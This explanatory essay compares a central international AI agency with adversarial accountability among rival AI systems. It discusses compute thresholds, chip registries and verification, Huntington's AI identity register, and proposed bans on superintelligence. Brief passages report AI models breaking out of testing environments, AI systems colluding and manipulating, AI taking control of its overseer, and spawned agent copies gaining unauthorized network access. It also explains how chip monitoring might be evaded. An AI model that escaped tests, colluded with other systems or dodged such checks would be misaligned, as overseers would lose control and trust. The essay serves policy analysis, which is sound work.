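# A central agency or adversarial accountability: two ways of governing advanced AI

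## The question and where it comes from

Proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ on who should oversee it. Some writers want a central agency, a single body with authority over all parties to register, inspect or license AI, or to set binding rules for it. Others distrust any single overseer and prefer adversarial accountability, an arrangement in which rivals have the means and the incentive to detect and expose one another's misconduct. Both approaches are familiar. A city health department inspects restaurants, and no restaurant can opt out. In court, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to look for flaws in a witness's story, so nobody relies on the judge to find them all.

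In a 2023 essay for WIRED, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, David Brin described the choice as "Huntington's proposed central agency or a looser, adversarially accountable arena". Brin is a science fiction novelist with a doctorate in physics, and he also wrote *The Transparent Society*, a nonfiction book on privacy and accountability. He calls the second model reciprocal accountability. The idea of rival machine minds holding each other accountable is older than his essay. A contributor to the Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* credits it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book of the same name appeared in 1988.

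The Huntington in Brin's sentence is Guy Huntington, a Canadian identity and authentication consultant whose past clients include Boeing, Capital One and the government of Alberta. He is not Samuel Huntington, the Harvard political scientist who wrote *The Clash of Civilizations* and died in 2008. The two are easy to confuse because a much more famous proposal for an AI agency came from Henry Kissinger, US secretary of state under Presidents Nixon and Ford, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) called for talks between the United States and China and, in the longer run, an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

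Brin and Guy Huntington are closer than Brin's phrase "central agency" suggests. Huntington's draft principles for the *OWASP Robot Security Project*, an initiative hosted by a software-security foundation, would give every robot, physical or virtual, a unique identifier and list it in a civil registry, roughly as states register births. But Huntington (2024), in *How Do I Trust Entities?*, leaves those registries under local political control and adds one global non-profit to set standards and watch for attacks. He also cites Brin's essay for a possible way to make an AI's identity harder to fake. Brin, in turn, accepts a good deal of regulation. When a reader of his blog wrote that competitive games need rules and referees, Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, replied that he agreed "at all levels". In a March interview, Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026),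 he called for a mandatory digital licence for every AI agent, a program that acts independently on someone's behalf.

Both men want powerful AI systems to carry identities that others can check, but they disagree about who should use those identities to catch wrongdoing. Huntington relies mainly on registries and the law behind them, and Brin on other AI systems that stand to gain from a successful accusation.

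### States, companies and AI systems

Oversight can work at the level of states, companies or AI systems, and the misconduct looks different at each. A state might build a weapon it had promised not to build. A company might skip a safety test, or run the test and hide the result. An AI system might defraud a customer and leave no usable trail.

At the level of AI systems, it is hard to identify what is being governed, a difficulty that the other two levels mostly lack. An inspector from a treaty body knows which country she is in, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that when an AI causes harm, the first legal problem will be to establish which AI did it. AI systems have no bodies, and they can copy themselves, split and merge. What looks like a single agent is often several running copies that draw on more than one underlying model.

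Kissinger and Allison write chiefly about states. They want new duties for companies, but their arms-control plan is between governments. Huntington and Brin write about AI systems, so comparing the Kissinger–Allison agency with Brin's arena compares answers to different questions. Washington could not learn from even a flawless register of AI agents whether Beijing was training a weapons model in a closed military facility. Nor would a flawless treaty between the two governments help a hospital check whether the diagnostic agent requesting a patient's file really works for the patient's doctor. A fair comparison has to apply both models of governance at the same level, whether to states or to AI systems.

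| | States | Companies | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central agency | An international agency comparable to the IAEA, as Kissinger and Allison propose | National rules that oblige companies to stress-test a new model before release, also from Kissinger and Allison | A unique identifier and registry entry for every robot, as Huntington proposes |
| Adversarial accountability | The Cold War understanding that neither superpower would interfere with the other's surveillance, which Kissinger and Allison recall | Competing firms that expose one another's cheating, the market rivalry Brin praises in WIRED | Rival AI systems that earn memory or processing power by reporting each other, Brin's proposal in WIRED |

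Adversarial accountability among states or among companies, where each checks the others and they have no common superior, is also called mutual monitoring.

A person can choose different rows in different columns, as Kissinger and Allison do. They eventually want an international agency, but they dismiss the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global body to control AI as a repeat of failed nuclear-era plans, because leading states would have to subordinate their own sovereignty. Much of the arms control they admire rested on two hostile powers watching each other. The levels also interact. Rival AI agents might need a central register before they can accuse one another by name, and a government that wants to escape a treaty can have a private company do the forbidden work.

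### What an overseer looks at, and how oversight fails

Verification means gathering evidence that a party is keeping a commitment, rather than taking its word for it. Kissinger and Allison think nuclear arms control succeeded where it did partly because warheads and missiles are physical objects that the other side can count. They expect AI to be much harder, since its main advances happen in people's heads and in laboratories, and outsiders can barely observe its deployment.

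This is why so many proposals turn to compute, the chips and processing that developers use to train and run AI. An overseer who cannot measure a risk directly may instead count something bulky that goes with it. England did this with its window tax from 1696. Assessors could not easily learn a household's income, but they could count its windows from the street. Owners responded by bricking windows up. Anyone who proposes to govern AI by counting chips has to expect similar workarounds, such as training methods that need fewer chips or undeclared data centers.

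The most important parties to monitor are frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There are only a few of them, which makes a central agency's job easier, just as a regulator who understands Boeing and Airbus understands most of the large passenger jet industry. The small number can help or hurt mutual monitoring, because a handful of rivals can watch each other closely but can also collude.

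Parties who are supposed to check one another collude when they agree, openly or tacitly, not to do so. For example, two farms might share a river, each with a duty to report the other for drawing too much water. If both overdraw and neither reports the other, the river runs dry despite the rule. The farmers can collude this way without ever discussing it. Brin's own publicity for his 2026 book, *AiLIEN MINDS*, describes AI systems that "collude and manipulate for advantage" once they have freedom to act, which is awkward for someone who defends having AI systems police one another.

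The corresponding weakness of a central agency is capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, or of its most powerful members. A standard example is the US Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads. By the middle of the twentieth century, many economists thought it mostly sheltered railroads and established trucking firms from competition. Capture seldom requires bribes, because the regulated industry has the experts and data that the agency needs and the jobs that its staff may later want.

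Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. When a fishing fleet stays in port so that the cod can recover, the one boat that keeps fishing catches more than before. Brin raises free riding as an objection to regulation in particular, since any nation or company may see an advantage in opting out. His own model has a similar problem, because a developer could leave the expensive work of investigating rivals to others and still benefit from a safer industry.

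### Four tests

Comparing these models requires criteria that either one could fail. The four most important are the past record of comparable institutions, feasibility, speed of adjustment and resistance to capture.

A past case supports a way of governing AI most strongly when an overseer caught a powerful party hiding something, early enough to matter, and the party then changed course. Catching a weak or clumsy offender is weaker evidence. A history with no detected violations is very weak evidence, because it would look the same whether nobody cheated or nobody checked. Precedents from other fields also count for less. Kissinger and Allison list the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons: private companies lead the work, the product is digital, and it spreads too quickly for the decades of negotiation that arms control took. Brin's precedents are limited too, because his lawyers,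 scientists and firms are all human or made up of humans, and no lawyer is a thousand times quicker than the opposing one.

Feasibility is about whether anyone could set up and enforce the arrangement, starting from the governments and companies that now exist. A central agency does well here if the leading powers would each accept inspectors in exchange for seeing into the others' laboratories, and if the agency could penalize a country that stayed out. Adversarial accountability needs several rivals of comparable strength that have separate interests and can actually see one another's conduct. Brin concedes that rivalry among AI systems is impossible if a corporation or a politburo controls them. Adversarial accountability also requires what he calls individuation, which means giving each powerful AI a distinct, checkable identity so that others can blame or reward a particular system.

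The third test is how long it takes to respond effectively to a new kind of misconduct. A good result is a response that arrives before the harm has spread widely. Both camps think existing institutions are too slow. Kissinger and Allison say the pace of AI makes lengthy negotiations impossible, and Brin compares human institutions to sloths and snails. A good score also requires a way to sort true accusations from false ones at a pace similar to that of the accusations themselves, because a rival that can denounce an offender within seconds can denounce an innocent competitor just as fast.

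Resistance to capture is whether oversight still works when the strongest party wants it to fail. A central agency passes if its inspectors can publish a finding against its largest funder and keep their jobs and access. For adversarial accountability, the equivalent danger is collusion, and the arrangement passes if at least one rival keeps reporting even when silence would benefit them all. An AI system could also end up controlling its overseer. Brin (2024), in *Contemplating life*, predicts that China's preference for central control will lead from "Politburo-controls-Skynet to Skynet-controls-Politburo", Skynet being the hostile machine intelligence in the *Terminator* films.

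Neither model is likely to do better on all four tests, because doing well on one can mean doing worse on another. An agency with enough power to act quickly is more valuable to capture, and the safeguards that protect it (appeals, rotating inspectors, votes among members) slow it down. Rivals who know one another well enough to detect cheating are also well placed to make a deal with each other.

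### Why the choice is pressing in late 2026

Much of the current political momentum favors international coordination. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6–7, 2026, and its new scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report there. Neither body inspects or licenses anyone. The next steps will fall to a new Secretary-General, since António Guterres is leaving after ten years (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). One candidate for the post wants AI regulation modelled on that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

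On September 23 the heads of major AI firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, appealed to the UN to regulate the technology they are building, according to an Associated Press account quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). A week earlier, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international inspectorate for chemical weapons, had argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Agreeing that somebody should coordinate does not settle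 whether that should be an agency with inspectors or a set of rivals with good reasons to watch one another.

Brin (2026) repeated in January that reciprocal competition is "really the only method that ever tamed human predators", and that synthetic minds could hold each other to account in the same way.

Engineers are already drafting the infrastructure that either model would need at the level of AI systems. AI Frontiers notes that the means to identify, track and control today's agents are still missing. The IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an Internet-Draft from April that has not been adopted as a standard, proposes a governance authority with registry operators and registrars below it, as in the internet's domain name system. It would also tie an agent's identity to a physical chip where one is available. The design therefore combines a central register with something very like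 Brin's hardware anchor. Such technical choices are hard to reverse once millions of agents depend on them.

Kissinger and Allison also wanted restraints in place before countries build AI into their security structures and before machines begin to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected within five years, or by 2028.

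## The case for a central international agency

Most of *The Path to AI Arms Control* is about getting Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to talk. Kissinger and Allison published it in *Foreign Affairs* on October 13, 2023, a month before both presidents were due in San Francisco for a summit of Pacific economies. The article proposed that the two discuss AI privately straight after the summit. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting risks. A group of American and Chinese scientists, chosen for their judgment and without formal government endorsement, would then help prepare the next round of talks.

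In the United States, Kissinger and Allison wanted the president and Congress to appoint a commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence. The commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including continually assessing the computing power needed to train models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. Every company able to train such a model would also set up a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work.

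In their second-to-last paragraph, Kissinger and Allison propose that countries with advanced AI programs negotiate an international framework, along with an agency comparable to the IAEA. They give the agency half a sentence and do not say who would belong to it, who would pay for it or what its inspectors could demand to see. The presidential talks, scientists' group and commission they propose earlier do not depend on the agency, so a reader could accept all three and still reject it. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco that November, two weeks before Kissinger died, and agreed to open talks on AI between their governments.

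### The nuclear lessons

The agency probably comes last partly because the United States once tried to start with one, for nuclear weapons, and failed. In 1946 it proposed to transfer its atomic bombs to a new UN authority, share its nuclear secrets, and forbid every nation to build such weapons. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

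According to *The Path to AI Arms Control*, a narrower approach worked, in which the two superpowers came to terms with each other first and then wrote rules for everyone else. Neither wanted the bomb to spread to other states, and each knew that a weapon stolen from its rival could be used against it, so they told each other how they kept their arsenals secure. Once both could retaliate after a first strike, they had reason to accept limits, and over the following decades they signed treaties on missile defenses, intermediate-range missiles and launchers. They also brought about the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which 186 countries have pledged not to build nuclear weapons.

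The comparison with the IAEA is harder to interpret than it looks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only countries without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to IAEA inspectors, and the American and Soviet arsenals stayed outside the system. An exact copy for AI would inspect everyone except the United States and China, which Kissinger and Allison call the only two AI superpowers. They may have wanted something stronger, but that would be open to the objection they raise against Gary Marcus's global body, that leading states will not subordinate their sovereignty.

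Much of their plan is domestic because private companies lead AI development, one of the differences they concede between AI and the bomb. Companies caught in what they call a "gladiatorial struggle" will give too little weight to the national interest, so Washington needs some control over its own developers before it can promise Beijing anything.

### What OpenAI's founders asked for

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had already proposed a more powerful body than Kissinger and Allison's, with authority over the developers themselves. It calls for "something like an IAEA" to oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how widely they deploy a model. Companies would first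 adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, then individual countries would make them law, and the international authority would follow.

The founders would exempt projects below the threshold from licenses and audits. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave each country to decide issues such as what an AI may say. The founders also suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability at the frontier, and that the new organization would back up the agreement. A week earlier, Quartz reported, Altman had asked Congress for a US agency to license large models.

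Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. Brockman supports Leading the Future, a political action committee that says AI rules would "stifle innovation" and that raised more than $125 million in a year, according to the historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Altman still runs OpenAI, whose leadership joined the September 2026 appeal to the UN for regulation, though that is much vaguer than asking for inspectors with power over its own data centers. The 2023 post is decent evidence that people at a leading developer thought such an agency could work, but it does little to show that they would submit to one today.

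### Belfield's four institutions

Neither proposal explains how an agency would get its information or what it could do to a country that defied it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gives the fullest answer in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He describes four institutions that governments could build up over years or decades.

Belfield starts from an objection that Kissinger and Allison also raise, that AI is intangible. He accepts that this is true of the finished model, which is a file, but not of the process of making it. Training a frontier model requires huge, expensive and power-hungry data centers full of specialized chips, and many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three suppliers worldwide. He compares training to uranium enrichment, since both need a scarce input that governments can track.

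The first institution is national regulation based on compute. A developer would face extra scrutiny once a training run passed 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that. Regulators would prefer to target dangerous abilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained. The threshold would rise over time so that it still applied to only a few companies, each perhaps once or twice a year.

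The second is an International AI Agency, which would write safety standards, monitor compliance, and help countries share in AI research and its benefits. In Belfield's design, the agency would check individual companies and data centers. Robert Trager and colleagues propose a rival design, modeled on the UN's civil aviation body, that would mainly certify national regulators. Belfield's agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes. It would start by comparing companies' conduct with their published promises, then add remote monitoring, and send inspectors only in the last stage. He notes that the IAEA, founded in 1957, had no model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s.

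The agency's power over governments would come from the third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Only about one in 400,000 chips is this advanced, so almost no ordinary trade would suffer. The chips also go out of date within a few years or even months, which makes them hard to stockpile. A country that lost access could keep its existing data centers but would soon fall behind.

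The fourth institution would build AI. Belfield expects training runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 if trends hold, each needing about as much electricity as a city of a million people. He suggests that the United States, its allies and the leading companies pool the cost, roughly as several governments did for the F-35 fighter. He ranks this joint project above purely private or purely national ones on five of seven qualities, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. It would be awkward for the agency, whose inspectors would have to judge a project that belonged to its own most powerful members.

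### One training run, step by step

Suppose a Canadian company, Northlight, wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has 100,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the run will take 7.5 million seconds, or 87 days. It would cross the threshold on day 29. If Northlight planned to stop on day 28, it would not have to announce the run in advance, but it would still have to test the model before release.

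Before training starts, Northlight notifies the Canadian government and submits a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The case covers the model's expected abilities, the company's testing plans, and its protections against theft. Independent assessors comment on it. In the mature version of the system, the government can forbid the run, much as regulators can refuse permission for a rocket launch.

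During the run, auditors need to know that Northlight is not training a second, undeclared model. One method is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips that the company has reported as free. A chip that is secretly in use answers late, so the auditor learns that it is busy but not what it is working on. If 5 percent of the supposedly free chips are in use, 100 random puzzles have a 99.4 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of reaching at least one of them. If only 1 percent are in use, about 460 puzzles give a 99 percent chance. Training on a small number of diverted chips would also be slow. With 5,000, Northlight would need 19 months to reach the threshold.

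The international agency then compares Northlight's reports with its published commitments and with the findings of Canada's safety institute. Its inspectors may later visit and open randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring hardware. They do not need to read Northlight's code. Belfield includes this limit partly because American drug companies, worried about trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty in the 1990s. After independent evaluators have tested the finished model, the Canadian government can approve its release, demand more safeguards or send it back for further training.

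Now suppose Northlight cheats by shipping chips to a warehouse overseas. Random checks at its declared data center will never find them, so Belfield adds a registry that records every advanced chip and each of its owners. Auditors can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. If the chip is 8,000 kilometers away, the reply takes at least about 53 milliseconds, the time light needs to make the round trip. If a chip goes missing, the last registered owner is responsible.

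If the Canadian government is part of the scheme, the agency can declare Canada non-compliant, and the chip-exporting countries then stop deliveries. This would not end the current run, because Northlight already has its chips. Belfield's toughest option would end it by requiring each chip to have a regularly renewed digital approval from an outside party, without which the chip would slow down or stop.

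Chip denial works against importers such as Canada, but it would be hard to use against the United States, which is home to most frontier developers and designs most of the leading chips itself. Only Taiwan, which manufactures them, or the Netherlands, which supplies the key machines, could plausibly cut it off, and both depend on American protection. Belfield also expects China to stay out at first, because of its rivalry with Washington, its anger over export controls and allied fears of spying. His agency would therefore start as an alliance that has inspectors, whereas Kissinger and Allison wanted a US–Chinese understanding first.

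National regulation has also weakened in the United States since Belfield wrote. He was building on a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The White House asked Congress in March 2026 not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, Ferguson reports, and an order that June asked some developers to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Washington can still act abruptly. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of its cyber-capable Mythos model, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and the company had to disable them, according to Andrea Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026). So a government can block a release without any agency, but foreign governments get no say in the decision and no evidence about the model.

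### Why one body

If twenty countries require six months of safety testing and a twenty-first requires none, every developer has a reason to put its next data center there. The other twenty then have a reason to relax their rules before the investment leaves. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. A shared standard makes the haven easier to recognize, but countries need a shared penalty, such as loss of access to chips, to make it unattractive.

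National regulators also cannot reassure rival governments through their own inspections. A British regulator's approval of a British model may satisfy the British public, but a rival government will wonder whether the regulator went easy on a domestic company. An outside inspector can vouch for each side to the other. Advocates of an agency see this as the answer to racing, because governments have less reason to rush when they can see their rivals holding back.

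A single rulebook would also save money. Developers do not want to send slightly different versions of the same information to a dozen governments, or repeat a training run to satisfy each of them. People who can test frontier models may be the scarcest resource. The US government's AI testing center has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top lab earns. If governments pooled their efforts, one institute could specialize in biological risks and another in working out what happens inside a model.

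These savings are a good argument for cooperation but a weak one for a powerful agency, because a network of national institutes could agree on common tests and divide up the work. The arguments about havens and outside inspection are stronger, because preventing havens and carrying out inspections both require a body that can act within a country even when its government objects.

Countries without frontier developers have a different complaint, which is that they will live with the consequences of decisions made in California or Beijing but have no regulator that developers in either place would listen to. Mary Robinson has pressed this point for longer than most. In May 2023, The Elders, the group of former leaders she then chaired, said that the world could not leave the AI industry to regulate itself. In *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*, published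 after the Seoul AI summit a year later, she welcomed US–Chinese collaboration at the summit but noted that the commitments were still voluntary, and repeated the Elders' call for an international AI safety body.

The precedents that Robinson and Üzümcü cited in 2026 show that governments have been willing to build such bodies, but not how well the inspectors performed. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, where Üzümcü used to work, visit ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons sites. In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, UN human rights chief Volker Türk gave a more immediate reason for an agency, calling voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

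Some supporters want an agency with much less power. One proposal, in an essay published by the National University of Singapore, is for a globally representative International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a shared evidence base, support common testing standards and help poorer countries benefit from AI, but would not license every model. Such an agency is easier to join and gives small states a voice, but it could do little about Northlight's warehouse.

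Giving every country a voice is also hard to reconcile with Belfield's means of enforcement. The IAEA has 178 member states, whereas the chip agreement would depend on a handful of producers, the United States and some of its allies, to decide who else may buy chips. Belfield admits that critics could call this as unfair as the nuclear treaty's division between countries that may have the bomb and those that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers who might resent it.

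### Détente without inspectors

In June 2026 Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, revived the first part of Kissinger and Allison's plan, a bargain between the two leading powers, but left out the agency. He sees two races, one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. He wants the companies to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also wants the two governments to jointly prevent the spread of models as capable as Mythos, which had found a 27-year-old flaw in a respected operating system used to run firewalls.

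Ferguson's argument for the second deal begins with China's position in mid-2026. China had no equivalent of Mythos and could not make the most advanced chips at scale, so Xi had reason to fear a cyberattack that he could not match. Ferguson thinks Xi's most obvious response would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and, with it, of TSMC, which makes nearly all of those chips. China might manage this without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to object. The United States would be badly placed to resist, because it is short of munitions after its war with Iran and pays more in interest than it spends on defense. Both sides would therefore gain from a deal before the crisis came.

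Ferguson's argument is weakest where he claims that China will want limits because it is behind. He points out that the Soviet Union refused to discuss arms limits until it had caught up, and China could easily refuse an agreement that froze an American lead for the same reason. Time is also short. Anthropic estimated in the spring that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, so the ability Ferguson wants to contain may already be spreading. He also doesn't say who would check that neither side was passing such models on.

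In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal that gives verification a bigger role. It calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies in several countries would continue to develop AI, but over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Inspecting or prohibiting

An inspecting agency assumes that companies will build very powerful AI and tries to make sure they do it safely. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to agree to ban superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than people and able to overpower a state's security institutions. He argues that nobody knows how to control such a system and that no technical solution is in sight. If he is right, Belfield's safety case would fail at the first step, because an inspector could not reliably tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one.

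The OpenAI founders also described safety as an unsolved research problem, but they thought stopping would be riskier than continuing. The cost of building superintelligence falls every year and the number of builders is growing, so in their view a ban would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Miotti replies that the industry is easy to monitor for now. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, and large data centers are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists used freely available images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

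The surveillance objection applies to the founders' proposal almost as much as to a ban, because a licensing agency also has to find the developers who never applied for a license. A ban makes the inspector's job simpler in one respect, since any sufficiently large training run is a violation and nobody has to judge whether it was safe. But a ban also leaves an ambitious developer no legal way to proceed, which creates a stronger motive to hide.

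A ban still needs someone to enforce it. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed outlawing training above a fixed amount of computing power and negotiating an international agency to enforce the limit. His 2026 essay relies on member states to answer violations with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, which is closer to mutual monitoring than to a central agency. The chemical weapons treaty combines a complete ban with a permanent inspectorate to check compliance.

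The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, has drafted the most detailed prohibition. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), signatories would neither develop superintelligence nor let anyone in their territory work toward it. If other methods failed, they could carry out limited cyber or military strikes on facilities developing it, which goes far beyond anything in Belfield's design. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the plan would be technically sufficient today but concede that the political will is missing. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global governance may become possible only in a crisis.

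Kissinger and Allison would put a ban in the same category as Marcus's global body. They say that no great power has ever given up a new technology while it feared that a competitor might use it against them. Des Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, offers the reply that no state has an interest in anyone, itself included, building something that nobody can control. The historical pattern comes from weapons, such as bombs, that governments could control. Browne's reply works only if leaders believe that they could not control superintelligence. A government that trusts its own engineers to keep control will see superintelligence as one more weapon it must have.

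## A central register of AI systems

Guy Huntington's register would cover AI systems themselves, whereas the agencies in the last section would watch governments and companies. He wants banks and hospitals to be able to rely on each system's entry as they rely on a person's birth certificate.

Huntington credits the idea partly to Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who told him that an AI system could produce bots at "awesome speeds per second". A bot created in one country can be working in all the others a second later. Huntington concluded that existing registries could not cope, and many of them still issue paper documents that are easy to forge. Only systems that pose enough risk would have to be registered. He gives no threshold, so a legislature would have to decide whether to include, say, a scheduling assistant.

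### Who would run the register

Huntington keeps the registries under local control because he expects states and provinces to guard their jurisdiction. When a registry accepts an AI system, it writes an identifier into the system's source code and sends a signed copy to a separate file belonging to the system. The record covers the system's legal identity, the fact that it is a machine, and its legal relationships, such as which doctor a bot works for.

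Other parties see the file only with the system's consent, which software gives on its behalf. How much they see depends on the stakes. At the lowest level, a bot proves only that it is a bot. At the next, it shows its registered identity, and the other party can check the registry's signature. For riskier dealings, a notary confirms the identity with the registry, and in court the registry itself vouches for it. Huntington prefers notaries because letting billions of people and machines query the registries directly would give criminals too many ways in.

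Requiring consent to read a record makes more sense for people, since few of us want strangers reading our records, than for a bot suspected of fraud. Investigators would need to see the bot's file without asking it, and Huntington doesn't explain how they could do so before a case reaches court.

His global non-profit would also be more powerful than an ordinary standards body. It would rate new threats around the clock, and governments and companies would have to respond to a very high rating within hours. Hundreds of local offices would issue the names, but the non-profit would run the databases that hold every system's file, partly so that no system could delete its own file. Huntington doesn't want the non-profit's administrators to be able to read or change the files, but he leaves open how to prevent this.

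He wants the non-profit to have over $1 billion a year, funded by a very small fee on each registration. There are about 190 million births and deaths worldwide each year, so a fee on those alone would have to exceed $5. The fee would be very small only if registries also charged it for enormous numbers of bots.

Huntington's "guesstimate" is that writing identities into AI systems would cost $1.3–1.9 billion over three years. The full scheme, which also rebuilds the identity system for people, would cost $21–35 billion. Each state or provincial registry would need a subsidy of $500–900 million to convert, or $6.5–11.7 billion for Canada's 13 provinces and territories. He rates the chances of most jurisdictions adopting the scheme quickly as "slim to none", and hopes that one country will go first to gain a commercial advantage.

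### MedBot, from registration to revocation

In WIRED, Brin singled out one of Huntington's examples, a diagnostic AI called MedBot. It needs patients' data, its functions can change within seconds, and it must leave a trail that people or other bots can examine. In Huntington's version, MedBot belongs to Dr. Jane Doe, who uses it at Acme Health. Suppose she works in Ontario.

Ontario's registry adds an entry for MedBot, links it to Dr. Doe's entry, and writes the identifier into MedBot's code. Huntington admits he doesn't know how to make this last step tamper-proof.

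MedBot then asks a hospital in Ohio for a patient's scans. It provides its identity and a signature from Dr. Doe, and the hospital checks both almost instantly. The hospital still has to decide whether Dr. Doe is treating this patient, which it cannot learn from an identity register. MedBot also has to log in to Acme's systems. One option Huntington gives is for MedBot to use Dr. Doe's password and a four-digit code from her phone. MedBot might one day read the code itself, and anyone who hijacked it would then have both the password and the code.

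A few seconds later, MedBot stops reading scans and starts adjusting a drug dose. Its entry in the register is still accurate, because its name and doctor haven't changed, but a mistake could now kill someone. Huntington wants the parties to reassess the risk during the session and demand stronger proof if the risk has risen, as a bank does when a customer makes an unusual withdrawal. He says nobody has built this for AI agents. If the stronger proof is Dr. Doe's fingerprint, MedBot will have to wait until she is free to provide it.

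The registry records that MedBot exists and whom it works for. Only Acme and the hospital know what it did, so they have to keep the logs and tie each action to MedBot's identifier.

Suppose the dose was wrong and the patient complains. Huntington's court-level check suggests how a case might begin, though he sets out no complaints procedure. The patient's lawyer takes the identifier from the hospital's log to Ontario's registry, which certifies when it registered MedBot and for whom. Dr. Doe can then hardly deny that the agent was hers. The court still has to decide whether the fault lay in her instructions, Acme's settings or the developer's model.

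The registry could take MedBot out of service by marking its entry as revoked, and any hospital that checked would turn it away. But Huntington would let a hospital skip that check and trust the stored signature, so a hospital in a hurry might keep admitting MedBot. He also says he doesn't know how anyone would establish that a registered bot no longer exists.

### What counts as the same system

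Revocation is harder still if MedBot is no longer a single program. Suppose it made 40 copies of itself to clear a backlog. Most have since shut down, and Acme has retrained one of the survivors for children's medicine. A clerk revoking MedBot's entry would first have to decide which programs it covers.

| The entry stands for | After MedBot makes 40 copies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model file | All of them share one entry | One hospital's bad settings count against every user of the model, and retraining creates a new file |
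| Each running copy | The registry needs 40 new entries | Most copies vanish before anyone complains |
| The chip it runs on | Copies on the same machine share an entry | A copy that moves to another machine leaves its history behind unless someone records the move |
| The person or company responsible | Nothing changes | Nobody can tell which copy made the mistake |

Huntington leans towards separate entries for bots, linked to the system that made them. At 1,000 new bots a second, one AI system would generate 86 million entries a day. About 360,000 people are born each day, a number the system would reach in six minutes. Huntington fears that a hostile state could flood a registry this way, and he has no defense to offer. According to WIRED, he has also considered copies that serve a larger entity as ants serve a colony, in which case registering the larger entity might make more sense.

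Merging agents creates a worse problem, because if Acme combines MedBot's memory with another agent's, it isn't obvious whether the new system inherits the complaint against MedBot.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two problems, thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. In the paper's hypothetical, set in 2030, a user lets an assistant improve her slow internet. It spawns 17 copies, which bring in other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because her home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no one claims the one that approved the connection. Thin identity would at least let the investigators find the people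 behind each agent, but they would still not know how many AI actors were involved.

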